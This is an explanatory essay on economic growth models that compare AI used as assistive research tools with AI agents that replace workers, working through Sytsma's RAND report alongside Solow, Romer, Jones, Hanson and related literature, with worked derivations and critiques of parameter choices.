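# Modelling economic growth with autonomous AI agents and with AI limited to assistive tools

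## The growth theory behind the comparison

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists study it with models, which are small systems of equations that relate output to the workers, machines and knowledge that produce it. Some economists now include artificial intelligence in these models to estimate how much faster an economy would grow if AI could do the work itself rather than only help people do it. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

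That spread partly reflects different guesses about how capable AI will become, but it also depends on whether the equations treat AI as a tool or as an agent. An assistive tool raises a person's output but produces nothing without one. An autonomous agent performs tasks without a person, at least as well as a person would, and its owner can copy it by adding hardware. A firm with a thousand staff has a use for about a thousand copies of a tool, but it can run as many agents as it can buy computers for.

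Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the same model to compare a Tool World, where AI is only ever a tool, with an Agent World, where AI can replace people. Both worlds start in 2025 with the same output, capital, population and technology, and the simulations run to 2045. The growth gap, which is annual output growth with agents minus annual output growth with tools, averages 3.8 percentage points across the simulations. Sytsma presents the two worlds as outer bounds rather than predictions, and assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy absorbs them without friction.

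Most of the equations in Sytsma's model are decades old, and much of the gap between the two worlds follows from them without any assumptions specific to AI.

### Why more machines are not enough

The first equation describes how an economy makes goods and services:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and L is the number of workers. A is the technology level, the stock of useful ideas, which raises the output of all labour. Because A multiplies L, doubling technology has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. The exponent α lies between zero and one and sets the weight of capital; Sytsma uses 0.35, a standard value. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function.

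If a country doubles both its machines and its workers, output doubles, but if it adds only machines, each additional one raises output by less. With α set at 0.35, an economy that produces 100 units would produce 127 with twice the machines, 147 with three times as many, and 162 with four times as many, given the same workers and technology. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains that workers eventually become fully occupied with the machines they already run, so another machine adds very little.

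In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow assumed that a society saves a constant share of its output, turns the savings into new capital, and has a labour force that grows at a steady rate. Some of the new capital each year goes to equip new workers. When workers have few machines, savings more than cover this need, so capital per worker rises. As machines per worker increase, the capital needed for new workers rises in proportion, but savings rise more slowly because each added machine adds less output than the last. Eventually savings are only enough to equip the new workers, and both capital and output per worker stop rising.

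With a Cobb-Douglas production function and unchanging technology, output per worker settles at (s/n)^(α/(1−α)), where s is the saving rate and n is the growth rate of the labour force. If α is 0.35, permanently doubling the saving rate eventually raises output per worker by about 45 percent. Output per worker then stops rising, so saving more cannot sustain growth in income per person.

Rising technology can sustain growth in output per person. If A grows by 2 percent a year, each worker supplies 2 percent more effective labor each year, capital accumulates to match, and output per person grows by 2 percent a year in the long run. But Solow treated technology as coming from outside the model, so his theory explained how an economy responds to technological progress but not what causes it.

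### What makes ideas different from machines

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, brought technology inside the model by treating it as the product of research that firms undertake for profit. Romer started from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas a machine is a rival good, which one worker cannot use while another is using it. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates the difference with office work. A million workers need a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program has to be written only once.

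Romer illustrates the effect on production with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make twice as many, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the same design. If it had also spent twice the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive, it would have doubled every input and tripled the amount of storage it produced. Production therefore has increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together, but not to machines and workers alone.

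Romer contrasts a design with a skill, the ability to add, which is tied to a particular human body. A person with that skill cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. An autonomous agent does not fit neatly into either category. Its skills are software, so they cost almost nothing to copy, as a design does, but each working copy needs hardware, which is as rival as a factory. For growth theory, an agent is therefore a new kind of worker, one whose owner pays for training only once and whose numbers depend on investment.

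### The production of ideas

If ideas drive growth, the model needs an equation for where ideas come from. Sytsma uses a general form that runs through this literature, the idea production function:

dA/dt = λ R^β A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology that appears per year. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The constant λ sets the general productivity of research. β allows for duplication. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some of them find the same things.

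The knowledge exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects research. When φ is above zero, old discoveries help researchers make new ones, as calculus helped physicists. When φ is below zero, the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more effort. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and a given research team adds the same absolute amount to technology every year.

Sytsma's RAND report describes φ = 0 as Romer's model and a positive φ as diminishing returns, which doesn't match the equation it prints. In that equation, Romer's model is the case φ = 1, and a positive φ means that existing knowledge makes research more productive. The description would fit if the function were written with the growth rate of A on the left and a negative exponent on the right. Jones admits to switching between two such conventions, so the mistake is easy to make, but anyone working with the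 model should go by the equation.

Romer set φ = 1, which means that a fixed number of researchers raises technology by a fixed percentage every year, without end. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that with a growing population the growth rate in such a model itself grows exponentially, which did not happen in the twentieth century. Research effort rose many times over, while productivity growth in the United States held steady or declined.

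### The long-run growth rate

The repair came from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who kept Romer's account of research but let φ be less than one. The main result takes only a few lines. Divide both sides of the idea production function by A, so that the left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = λ R^β / A^(1−φ)

With φ below one, A sits in the denominator. As technology advances, the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same pace. The top grows at β times the growth rate of researchers, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times g_A. Set the two equal and rearrange:

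g_A = β × (growth rate of researchers) / (1−φ)

In this formula, growth depends only on how fast the research workforce grows, scaled by β and φ. The number of researchers and λ do not appear. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because it comes from deliberate research but lasts only while research effort keeps rising.

If β is 1, φ is 0.5 and the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 1/0.5, or 2 percent a year. These values are illustrative; estimates of φ differ widely, and some are negative. After 35 years, there are about 42 percent more researchers and technology has doubled. The denominator A^0.5 has also risen by about 42 percent, so the larger workforce still produces 2 percent growth a year.

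If the number of researchers stays constant, discovery never stops, but technology no longer grows at a steady exponential rate. Growth is still 2 percent in the first year, but it starts to slow at once. It falls to 1.4 percent after 41 years, when technology has doubled, and to 1 percent after a century.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Much of the argument about AI depends on the distinction between level effects and growth effects, which a third experiment with the same numbers illustrates. Suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight and then grows by 1 percent a year, as before. Technology growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent, then drifts back towards 2 percent because the larger stock of ideas makes further progress harder and the number of researchers is growing no faster than before. In the very long run, technology is four times as high as it would have been but grows at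 the old rate. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, which here would require faster growth in the number of researchers or a change in β or φ.

A level effect can look like a growth effect for a long time. In this example, growth takes about 40 years to fall halfway back, from 4 to 3 percent. The half-life formula in Jones's 2022 review gives the same figure. Over the first 20 years, technology grows by an average of 3.7 percent a year, 1.7 percentage points faster than on the old path, although the long-run rate has not changed. The speed of the return depends heavily on φ. For an economy whose growth is falling back from 2 to 1 percent, Jones puts the half-life at 14 years when φ is −2 and at about two centuries when φ is 0.8.

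Jones estimates that such level effects account for more than four fifths of the growth in US output per person since the 1950s, which has averaged roughly 2 percent a year. Population growth, the only source that can last forever in this theory, contributed 0.3 percentage points. The rest came from changes that have a ceiling: rising education (0.5 points), a larger share of people in work (0.2), a better match of people and resources to jobs and firms (0.3), and a rising share of people in research (0.7). Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the split between population growth and the rising research share depends on an assumed degree of increasing returns.

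Sytsma's simulations cover 20 years, and a level effect can take much longer than that to fade. A growth gap over that period may therefore include both level and growth effects, so it would be a mistake to treat the average for 2025 to 2045 as the permanent difference in growth between an economy with agents and one without.

### The limit that people set

A country can keep its research workforce growing by moving people out of other jobs. Sytsma assumes that this continues, with the research share of the labour force starting at 0.5 percent and growing at a relative rate of 1.8 percent a year. But this must eventually stop, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. Better training does not solve the problem either. Jones argues that 20 years of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, which is a level effect. A tool that makes every researcher, say, 50 percent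 more productive and then stops improving also has only a level effect. A tool that kept improving could do more, for as long as the improvement lasted.

The remaining factor is population, and Sytsma uses projections in which US population growth slows from about 0.7 percent a year in 2025 to 0.5 percent by 2045. With the illustrative values above, if the number of researchers grows by 0.5 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent. In models of this family, the supply of human researchers ultimately limits growth in output per person.

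In the late 1990s, several economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, challenged this premise with models in which a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Growth can then continue without population growth. Jones replied that this result requires two coincidences: the number of products must rise exactly in proportion to population, and φ must equal one within each product line. Later studies of single technologies and firms, which Jones reviews in the 2022 article, found that ideas were getting harder to find there too. The evidence favours Jones, though it has not entirely settled the objection.

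Agents would loosen the limit because R would no longer count only people. If AI can do research unaided, research effort grows with the stock of hardware, which an economy buys out of its output. In the loop Davidson describes, more ideas bring more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and more AI systems produce more ideas. A similar loop worked through population for most of history, when richer societies raised more children, and growth sped up over the centuries. That loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Davidson asks whether AI could restore the loop and bring explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising, with a threshold of 30 percent a year for the world economy.

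Growth in the equations is limited by the number of workers as well as the number of researchers. L in the production function is a count of people, and adding machines without adding people brings diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that machines able to replace workers in production would raise growth dramatically even if they did no research, since capital could then supply its own labour. They find the effect of automating research alone more doubtful.

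Both routes depend on how well AI can replace a person. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input or task can replace another. A commuter can take the tram instead of the bus with little loss, so the elasticity between them is high. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes can't make up for a missing right one.

The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one, the value for capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas function. Below one, each input is essential, and output depends increasingly on whichever is scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use the term "weak links" for this effect among tasks. When the elasticity between tasks is below one, those that improve slowly hold back total output, however fast the others improve. In *Agent World*, Sytsma takes the opposite extreme and makes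 agents and people perfect substitutes in production to get a strong upper bound on growth.

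## AI as a tool for workers and researchers

In Tool World, AI can only change how much people produce, and Sytsma lets it do that in one place, the research sector.

### A multiplier on research

Research effort in Tool World is the number of human researchers, L_R, scaled up by the help they get from AI:

R = (1 + ψ) L_R

If ψ (psi) is 0.5, a researcher with AI tools produces as many ideas as one and a half researchers without them. Sytsma tries values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeps ψ constant from 2025 to 2045 within each simulation.

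The evidence behind that range is hard to trace. In an appendix, Sytsma reports that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations and tasks, citing *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI blog post. That post is about the amount of computing used to train AI systems, and it appeared years before most people had used a chatbot or a coding assistant. The figures are plausible for office tasks, but a researcher who writes code 40 percent faster does not necessarily make 40 percent more discoveries.

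A constant multiplier has a level effect, like any one-off increase in the number of researchers. The size of that effect follows from the equation for technology growth, g_A = λR^β / A^(1−φ), since the long-run growth rate is the same with or without the tools. If R is 1.5 times as large and g_A is the same, A^(1−φ) must be 1.5^β times as large. Tools therefore raise the long-run level of technology by a factor of

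(1 + ψ)^(β/(1−φ))

Sytsma sets β to 1 and φ to 0.45, which makes the exponent about 1.8. With ψ at 0.5, technology is eventually about 2.1 times as high as it would be without tools. This ratio is 1.2 at the lowest value of ψ and 3.2 at the highest.

Very little of this gain arrives by 2045. In Sytsma's calibration, technology starts out growing by 0.9 percent a year and the number of human researchers rises by about 2.4 percent a year. If tools with a ψ of 0.5 arrive all at once in 2025, technology growth jumps to 1.35 percent, but after 20 years technology is only about 10 percent above the path without tools, compared with 109 percent eventually. This somewhat overstates the effect, since the 0.9 percent already includes whatever help researchers were getting from AI in 2025.

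### Tools that keep improving

The picture changes if the tools get better every year. Let the multiplier 1 + ψ grow at a rate g_T. Research effort then grows at the combined rate of researchers and tools, and the long-run formula becomes

g_A = β × (growth rate of researchers + g_T) / (1−φ)

With Sytsma's values, each percentage point of annual growth in the multiplier adds 1.8 percentage points to long-run technology growth. If the number of researchers grows by 0.5 percent a year, technology grows by 0.9 percent a year. If the multiplier also grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 2.7 percent a year for as long as the tools keep improving.

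If a tool's ψ climbs steadily from 0.1 in 2025 to 0.9 in 2045, staying within Sytsma's range, technology in 2045 is about 10 percent higher than it would be without tools. A constant ψ of 0.5 gives the same result, so a 20-year simulation would show little difference between the two in the level of technology. But by 2045 technology is growing by 2.3 percent a year with the rising ψ, compared with 1.8 percent with the constant ψ and 1.3 percent without tools, so the rising and constant paths diverge after that.

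The growth gap therefore rests partly on an assumption that help from tools stops improving, which the definition of an assistive tool does not require. In Agent World, research effort rises with the stock of computing hardware. In Tool World, hardware has no effect on ψ, even though Sytsma assumes that hardware prices fall by 15 percent a year, so a research assistant that runs on a hundred times as much hardware is no more helpful than before.

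A reasonable argument for a ceiling on ψ, though, is that tasks AI can't speed up still take time. If those tasks take half of a researcher's time, infinitely fast help with the rest only doubles the researcher's output, and ψ can't exceed 1. By the same arithmetic, Sytsma's top value of 0.9 corresponds to an infinitely fast tool that can't help with 53 percent of the work. For ψ to keep growing, AI has to help with more of a researcher's tasks. If people still do a tenth of the work unaided, output can rise to at most ten times its original level, and if they do none of it unaided, the tool has become an agent.

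### Tools in the production of goods

The production function in Tool World is the standard one, with no term for AI. Workers such as accountants and programmers get no direct help from AI, and they become more productive only when researchers use AI to discover something that raises A.

Trammell and Korinek observe that most estimates of AI's effect on growth focus on production and leave research aside, partly because economists understand production better. Two of the best known, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024), use the same formula but reach results that differ by a factor of ten.

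If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same inputs. In the formula, the overall rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, is the product of four numbers: the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, the average saving in labour costs, and the share of labour in total costs.

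An online comparison that researchers at MIT updated in November 2026, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, sets out both groups of inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
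| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input explains the disagreement. Changing only Acemoglu's exposed share to 60 percent would have raised the ten-year gain to 2.0 percent. The cost saving, which experiments can measure fairly directly, differs by a factor of only 1.5. Most of the gap comes from the inputs in the first two rows, which depend on judgments about how widely AI applies and how many firms will find it worth using.

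The MIT Stone Center also reports three scenarios for the years to 2030, published in 2026 by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of tasks, is adopted in 20 percent of the cases where it could help, and raises productivity by 0.7 percent over six years. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, is adopted in 60 percent of cases, cuts the cost of each by about 55 percent, and raises productivity by 13.4 percent, or 2.1 percentage points a year over the six years. All the gains in this family of estimates are level effects, so the annual rates do not carry over to later decades.

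Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra growth, about 0.2 percentage points a year, is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16 points for GDP. But the agreement is a coincidence, because Acemoglu counts savings in production while Tool World includes only gains in research. In an economy that used AI tools for both, the two effects would add up.

They may also be of similar size. Because A has an exponent of 0.65 in the production function, total factor productivity rises somewhat less than A does. With Sytsma's calibration, tools in research raise total factor productivity over ten years by 0.6 percent if ψ is 0.1, by 3.1 percent if it is 0.5, and by 5.7 percent if it is 0.9. This is almost the same as the range between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

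Leaving out production makes Tool World look poorer than it should, but it explains little of the growth gap, which averages 3.8 percentage points. Spread over 20 years, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent comes to about 0.3 points a year, and the extreme scenario's 13.4 percent to about 0.6. These figures exclude any extra investment that higher productivity might bring. People in Agent World would presumably have the same tools, which would make the correction even smaller.

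### Other ways to model research tools

A single number for ψ doesn't explain where better tools come from. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) criticise growth models for usually treating AI as something that makes research more efficient, without explaining how AI itself progresses. They offer three models that explain this progress. They keep human researchers in all three because they regard AI that could replace researchers as science fiction.

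The most useful of the three has two kinds of knowledge, general technology (A) and AI knowledge (A_AI), each with its own researchers, R₁ and R₂. Each kind helps with the discovery of the other. With the values that Almeida and colleagues choose for the United States, the equations are

growth of A = (A_AI × R₁)^0.8 / A^3.1

growth of A_AI = (A × R₂)^0.8 / A_AI^0.4

A_AI plays the same role here as Sytsma's 1 + ψ, except that it grows. The exponents measure how quickly ideas become harder to find, and they come from estimates for the whole US economy (3.1) and for semiconductors (0.4). If the number of researchers in each field grows by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 1.6 percent a year for general technology and 5.2 percent for AI knowledge.

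Almeida and colleagues stress that growth still depends on the number of researchers, and it does in this version. But if AI knowledge stayed constant, the first equation would give growth of only 0.26 percent a year. Improvements in the tools multiply the effect of a growing research workforce by six.

They also report that if the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, technology shrinks by 1.6 percent a year. This can't be right, because the right-hand side of each equation is always positive. Discovery would slow towards zero, but the stock of ideas would never fall.

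Whether growth settles down depends on the strength of the feedback loop between AI knowledge and general technology. A 1 percent increase in AI knowledge eventually raises general technology by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26 percent. A 1 percent increase in general technology eventually raises AI knowledge by 0.8/0.4, or 2 percent. A 1 percent increase in either one therefore leads to a further increase of 0.52 percent in itself, so each round is weaker than the last. If the further increase were more than 1 percent, growth would accelerate without limit, even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI agents.

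For that to happen, the second ratio would have to exceed 3.9 instead of being 2. Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that the industry gained nothing from progress elsewhere. The two-field model assumes it did gain, so the right value here is probably lower than 5. Still, the paper's conclusion that explosive growth would take "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values" depends heavily on a number that economists know only roughly.

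In their other models, AI changes the exponents of the idea production function. One supposes that AI weeds out dead ends, so that adding researchers pays off more as AI improves. With a growing research workforce, growth then rises without limit. With a constant workforce, technology grows at a steady rate that is proportional to the rate at which AI improves. (The formula that Almeida and colleagues print for this case is upside down, and would have stronger AI slowing growth. The error enters when they swap two growth rates between one line of the derivation and the next.)

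In the remaining model, AI helps researchers use what others have already discovered. The knowledge exponent φ is the natural logarithm of the sum of an adjustable constant and the ratio of AI knowledge to general technology. With the constant at zero and a starting ratio of about 0.025, φ begins at −3.7. It reaches 1, the value at which a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, once the ratio has risen about 108-fold. In the model, the ratio levels off, so AI alone does not cause explosive growth, although growth can temporarily overshoot along the way.

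*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018), by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas allow about a thousand combinations and twenty allow about a million. Researchers can't examine them all, so the model includes a parameter, here called κ, for how well they search. When κ is zero, their output rises only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, and the model reduces to the standard idea production function. Output rises much faster if κ is above zero. For example, if a researcher's accessible ideas increase from 10 to 80, output rises 8-fold with κ at zero and 255-fold with κ at 0.1.

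In this model, different kinds of research tool have very different effects. A tool that makes researchers faster by a fixed amount has a level effect, as in Tool World. A better search engine gives them access to more of the existing literature, which raises φ and the long-run growth rate. A tool that permanently raised κ, by predicting which combinations are worth trying, would produce explosive growth. Agrawal and colleagues think AI is well suited to this kind of prediction and point to its use in drug discovery. Since growth has not exploded, κ has presumably been zero so far. Trammell and Korinek suggest that part of the limit may lie in the human brain, which can't consider large combinations of ideas at once. If so, a tool that relies on a person to judge its best candidates might remove less of the limit than an agent would.

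### What measurements imply for ψ

Ideally, one would estimate ψ by comparing how many discoveries researchers make with and without AI. A 2024 paper on materials scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, seemed to come closest to this. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The remaining evidence is about how much time AI saves scientists and what they use it for.

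The best evidence on time savings comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and that they spend most of that time on more research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, this implies a ψ of about 0.2 (0.18 if AI does not help in the extra hours, and 0.21 if it helps as much then as in the rest of the week).

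That is already near the bottom of Sytsma's range, and the true value for discoveries may be lower. Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. If AI helps people think of hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, much of the saving only lengthens the backlog. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the tools help less with lab work. A longer backlog has some value because scientists can pick the most promising hypotheses from it, but far less than a matching increase in tested results.

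OpenAI's data on its own users fit this account. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists also went back to clarify, check or revise the AI's output after about a third of requests, which takes time. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, the scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and both this study and the Google one come from companies that sell the tools. A single survey also cannot show how fast ψ is rising, which matters more for long-run growth than its present value.

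Any estimate of ψ also depends on what one counts as output. If a software company's programmers write code twice as fast with AI but finish only 30 percent more programs, because review and testing take as long as before, ψ is 1 when measured by code and 0.3 when measured by finished programs. The long-run formula raises 1 + ψ to the power of 1.8, so a ψ of 1 would eventually make technology 3.5 times as high, and a ψ of 0.3 only 1.6 times. Finished programs are the better measure because the idea production function counts new technology that raises output, and unreleased code doesn't raise it.

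If every program takes the same mix of coding and other work, the same two figures imply that coding originally took about 46 percent of the time. Even instant coding would then raise the number of programs the company finishes by at most 86 percent. For ψ to exceed 0.86, AI would also have to speed up reviewing and testing.

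## AI agents as workers in production

In Agent World, AI joins the workforce directly. Sytsma's production function becomes

Y = K^α [A(L_H + ωL_AI)]^(1−α)

L_H is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of agents, and ω (omega) is the number of people whose work one agent can do. The sum in round brackets is the effective labour force. If an economy has 100 million human workers, adding 20 million agents with an ω of 5 doubles its effective labour force.

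Sytsma tries values of ω from 1 to 10, which leaves out agents that produce less than an average worker. The top value allows for long hours and speed. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so it reaches 10 if it is also a little over twice as fast as a person. But the same calibration gives each agent enough computing power for only 5.7 hours of work a day. Running nonstop would take about four times as much hardware, so the higher values of ω include some work that the model's hardware could not do.

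Because the equation adds agents to people, the two are perfect substitutes. Each agent replaces the same number of people, regardless of how many have already been replaced. If ω is 2, fifty agents can replace a hundred people as easily in the last department a firm switches to agents as in the first. Agents don't have to match people's skill to be perfect substitutes. If ω were 0.1, ten agents would be a perfect substitute for one person. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI mostly find that AI and people complement each other instead.

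### When investment can build workers

Adding machines alone brings diminishing returns, but doubling both machines and the effective workforce doubles output. In Agent World, an economy can buy the extra labour with part of its output, just as it buys machines.

To see the effect on growth, suppose that agents so far outnumber people that human labour hardly matters, and that technology and prices stay fixed. Each year the economy spends a share s of its output on ordinary capital, which wears out at a rate δ, and a share s_c on computing hardware. The hardware costs P_c per unit, wears out at a rate δ_c and supports χ agents per unit.

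If output grows at a steady rate g, both stocks have to grow at g too. Investment in ordinary capital, sY, must therefore replace what wears out (δK) and add the growth (gK), which makes the ratio of capital to output s/(g+δ). By the same reasoning, the ratio of the agents' effective labour, technology included, to output is X/(g+δc), where

X = A × ω × χ × s_c/P_c

X is the amount of new effective labour that the economy buys each year per unit of output. Dividing the production function by Y then gives

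1 = (s/(g+δ))^α × (X/(g+δc))^(1−α)

The size of the economy cancels out of this equation. Unlike in Solow's model, any growth rate that solves it can continue indefinitely without better technology, because capital is no longer combined with a fixed supply of workers.

With s at 0.25, δ at 0.05, δc at 0.15 and α at 0.35, the solutions are:

| X | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0.063 | 0% |
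| 0.086 | 2% |
| 0.12 | 5% |
| 0.19 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 20% |
| 0.54 | 30% |

(The main text of Sytsma's report puts δc at 10 percent, while its table and appendix put it at 15 percent. At 10 percent, the value of X that gives 5 percent growth here would give 7.6 percent.)

If X is below 0.063, agents cannot sustain growth, because the economy cannot both replace worn-out hardware and keep expanding. Agents still raise output, though. With a constant human workforce and an X of 0.04, output eventually reaches 2.7 times what it would be without agents, and then stops growing. Perfect substitutes for people can therefore have either a level effect or a growth effect, depending on how cheap and productive they are.

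### Why growth accelerates when technology improves

Technology (A) is one of the factors in X, so the growth rate rises when A rises. Doubling A in the economy that grows by 5 percent a year raises growth to nearly 14 percent. If A rises by only 1 percent a year, growth takes about 44 years to go from 5 to 10 percent and then keeps rising, whereas in Solow's model it would settle at a steady rate.

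Trammell and Korinek describe robots whose numbers double in the first year and triple in the second. They add that once machines can do the work, firms gain most from research that makes machines reproduce faster, which would strengthen this acceleration. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models firms that use data from production to automate more tasks, similarly finds that growth stays finite if the productivity of capital is fixed and becomes explosive if productivity rises with output.

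Cheaper hardware raises X in the same way, and does so much faster if prices fall by 15 percent a year, as Sytsma assumes. In under three years, X would rise enough to take long-run growth from 5 to 10 percent, although actual growth would lag while the stock of agents built up. This source of acceleration eventually runs out because hardware prices in the model reach a floor, whereas improvements in technology have no such limit.

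### Hanson's machine workers

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to human ones in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His model also includes ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them. In the model, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year while machine workers are too expensive to use. Once firms use them, it grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

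Nearly all of the 45 percent comes from falling computer prices. With machine workers, Hanson's formula would give only 4.3 percent if prices stopped falling, and about 23 percent if they fell by 15 percent a year. To keep the estimate conservative, Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling the workers, computers and other capital raises output by only about 70 percent. Growth in this model therefore requires technology to keep improving or prices to keep falling, whereas agents in Sytsma's equation can sustain growth without either.

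In another version of the model, technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24, and raising the exponent on computers by the same amount, then turns steady growth into growth that accelerates without limit. This sensitivity makes the calibration hard to rely on.

Wages in the main version fall about as fast as computer prices, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to hire a machine for the same job. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, while people who own a constant share of the capital grow rich. If customers insist on human workers for some services, wages can rise with output, though growth is then somewhat slower.

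### AI as part of the capital stock

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, count AI as capital rather than labour. Their economy consists of tasks that differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. When the threshold passes the most complex task, the production function becomes

Y = A(K + L)

A person and a unit of capital now each add the same amount, A, to output, however many machines there are. Growth can again continue even if technology stays fixed. In the baseline scenario, full automation takes 20 years and growth settles at 18 percent a year.

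This figure depends heavily on the saving rate. Long-run growth in the model is sA − δ, where s is the saving rate, A is 0.5 and depreciation, δ, is 10 percent. Korinek and Suh let households choose how much to save, and the high return on capital leads them to save 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, the same economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year. Sytsma instead fixes the saving rate between 20 and 30 percent. Economic theory doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, since Trammell and Korinek point out that people may save more or less when returns rise.

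Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They end up at A, which with these parameters is about 64 percent below the starting wage. In a faster scenario, where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. People lose the advantage of being scarce once there is too little capital per automated task relative to labour per remaining task. Trammell and Korinek show that other calibrations fit the same data but imply a different final wage, so the size of the fall is less certain than the mechanism.

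### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask what an AI worker would have to cost for output to grow by 30 percent a year with no technological progress. Their model is close to Agent World, with one stock of machines and another of workers, both of which investment can increase. Using figures for the US economy, they find that the cost per worker can be at most

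$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. If a society saves 20 percent of its output, the limit is about $15,000. That happens to match their estimate of what it costs to run as much computation as a human brain performs. The estimate is very uncertain, and if the true cost were ten times higher, 30 percent growth would require people to save everything they produce.

The formula also ignores depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu find that depreciation of about 30 percent a year doubles the required saving rate to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. Such fast depreciation is plausible for hardware, since their cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. But they also expect the cost of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in a little over eight years.

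Firms would want AI workers long before they became cheap enough to cause explosive growth. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, building a machine worker is profitable when it costs less than a person's wage divided by the return on capital. With Erdil and Besiroglu's United States figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, and α at 0.35, the break-even cost is about $790,000 per machine worker, if the machine lasts as long as other capital. Explosive growth at a 20 percent saving rate requires a cost about 50 times lower. Widespread, profitable use of agents would therefore be weak evidence that growth is about to explode.

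Erdil and Besiroglu also raise an objection to their own argument. When a country's population doubles, its output can double without anyone becoming richer, because twice as many people share it. Agents don't consume goods, so the extra output goes to the same number of people, who may not want many times more of the same goods. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would increase output enormously without new technology. This makes a large one-off increase believable, but 30 percent growth for 20 years would multiply output 190-fold, and it is less clear that people would value so much more of what already exists.

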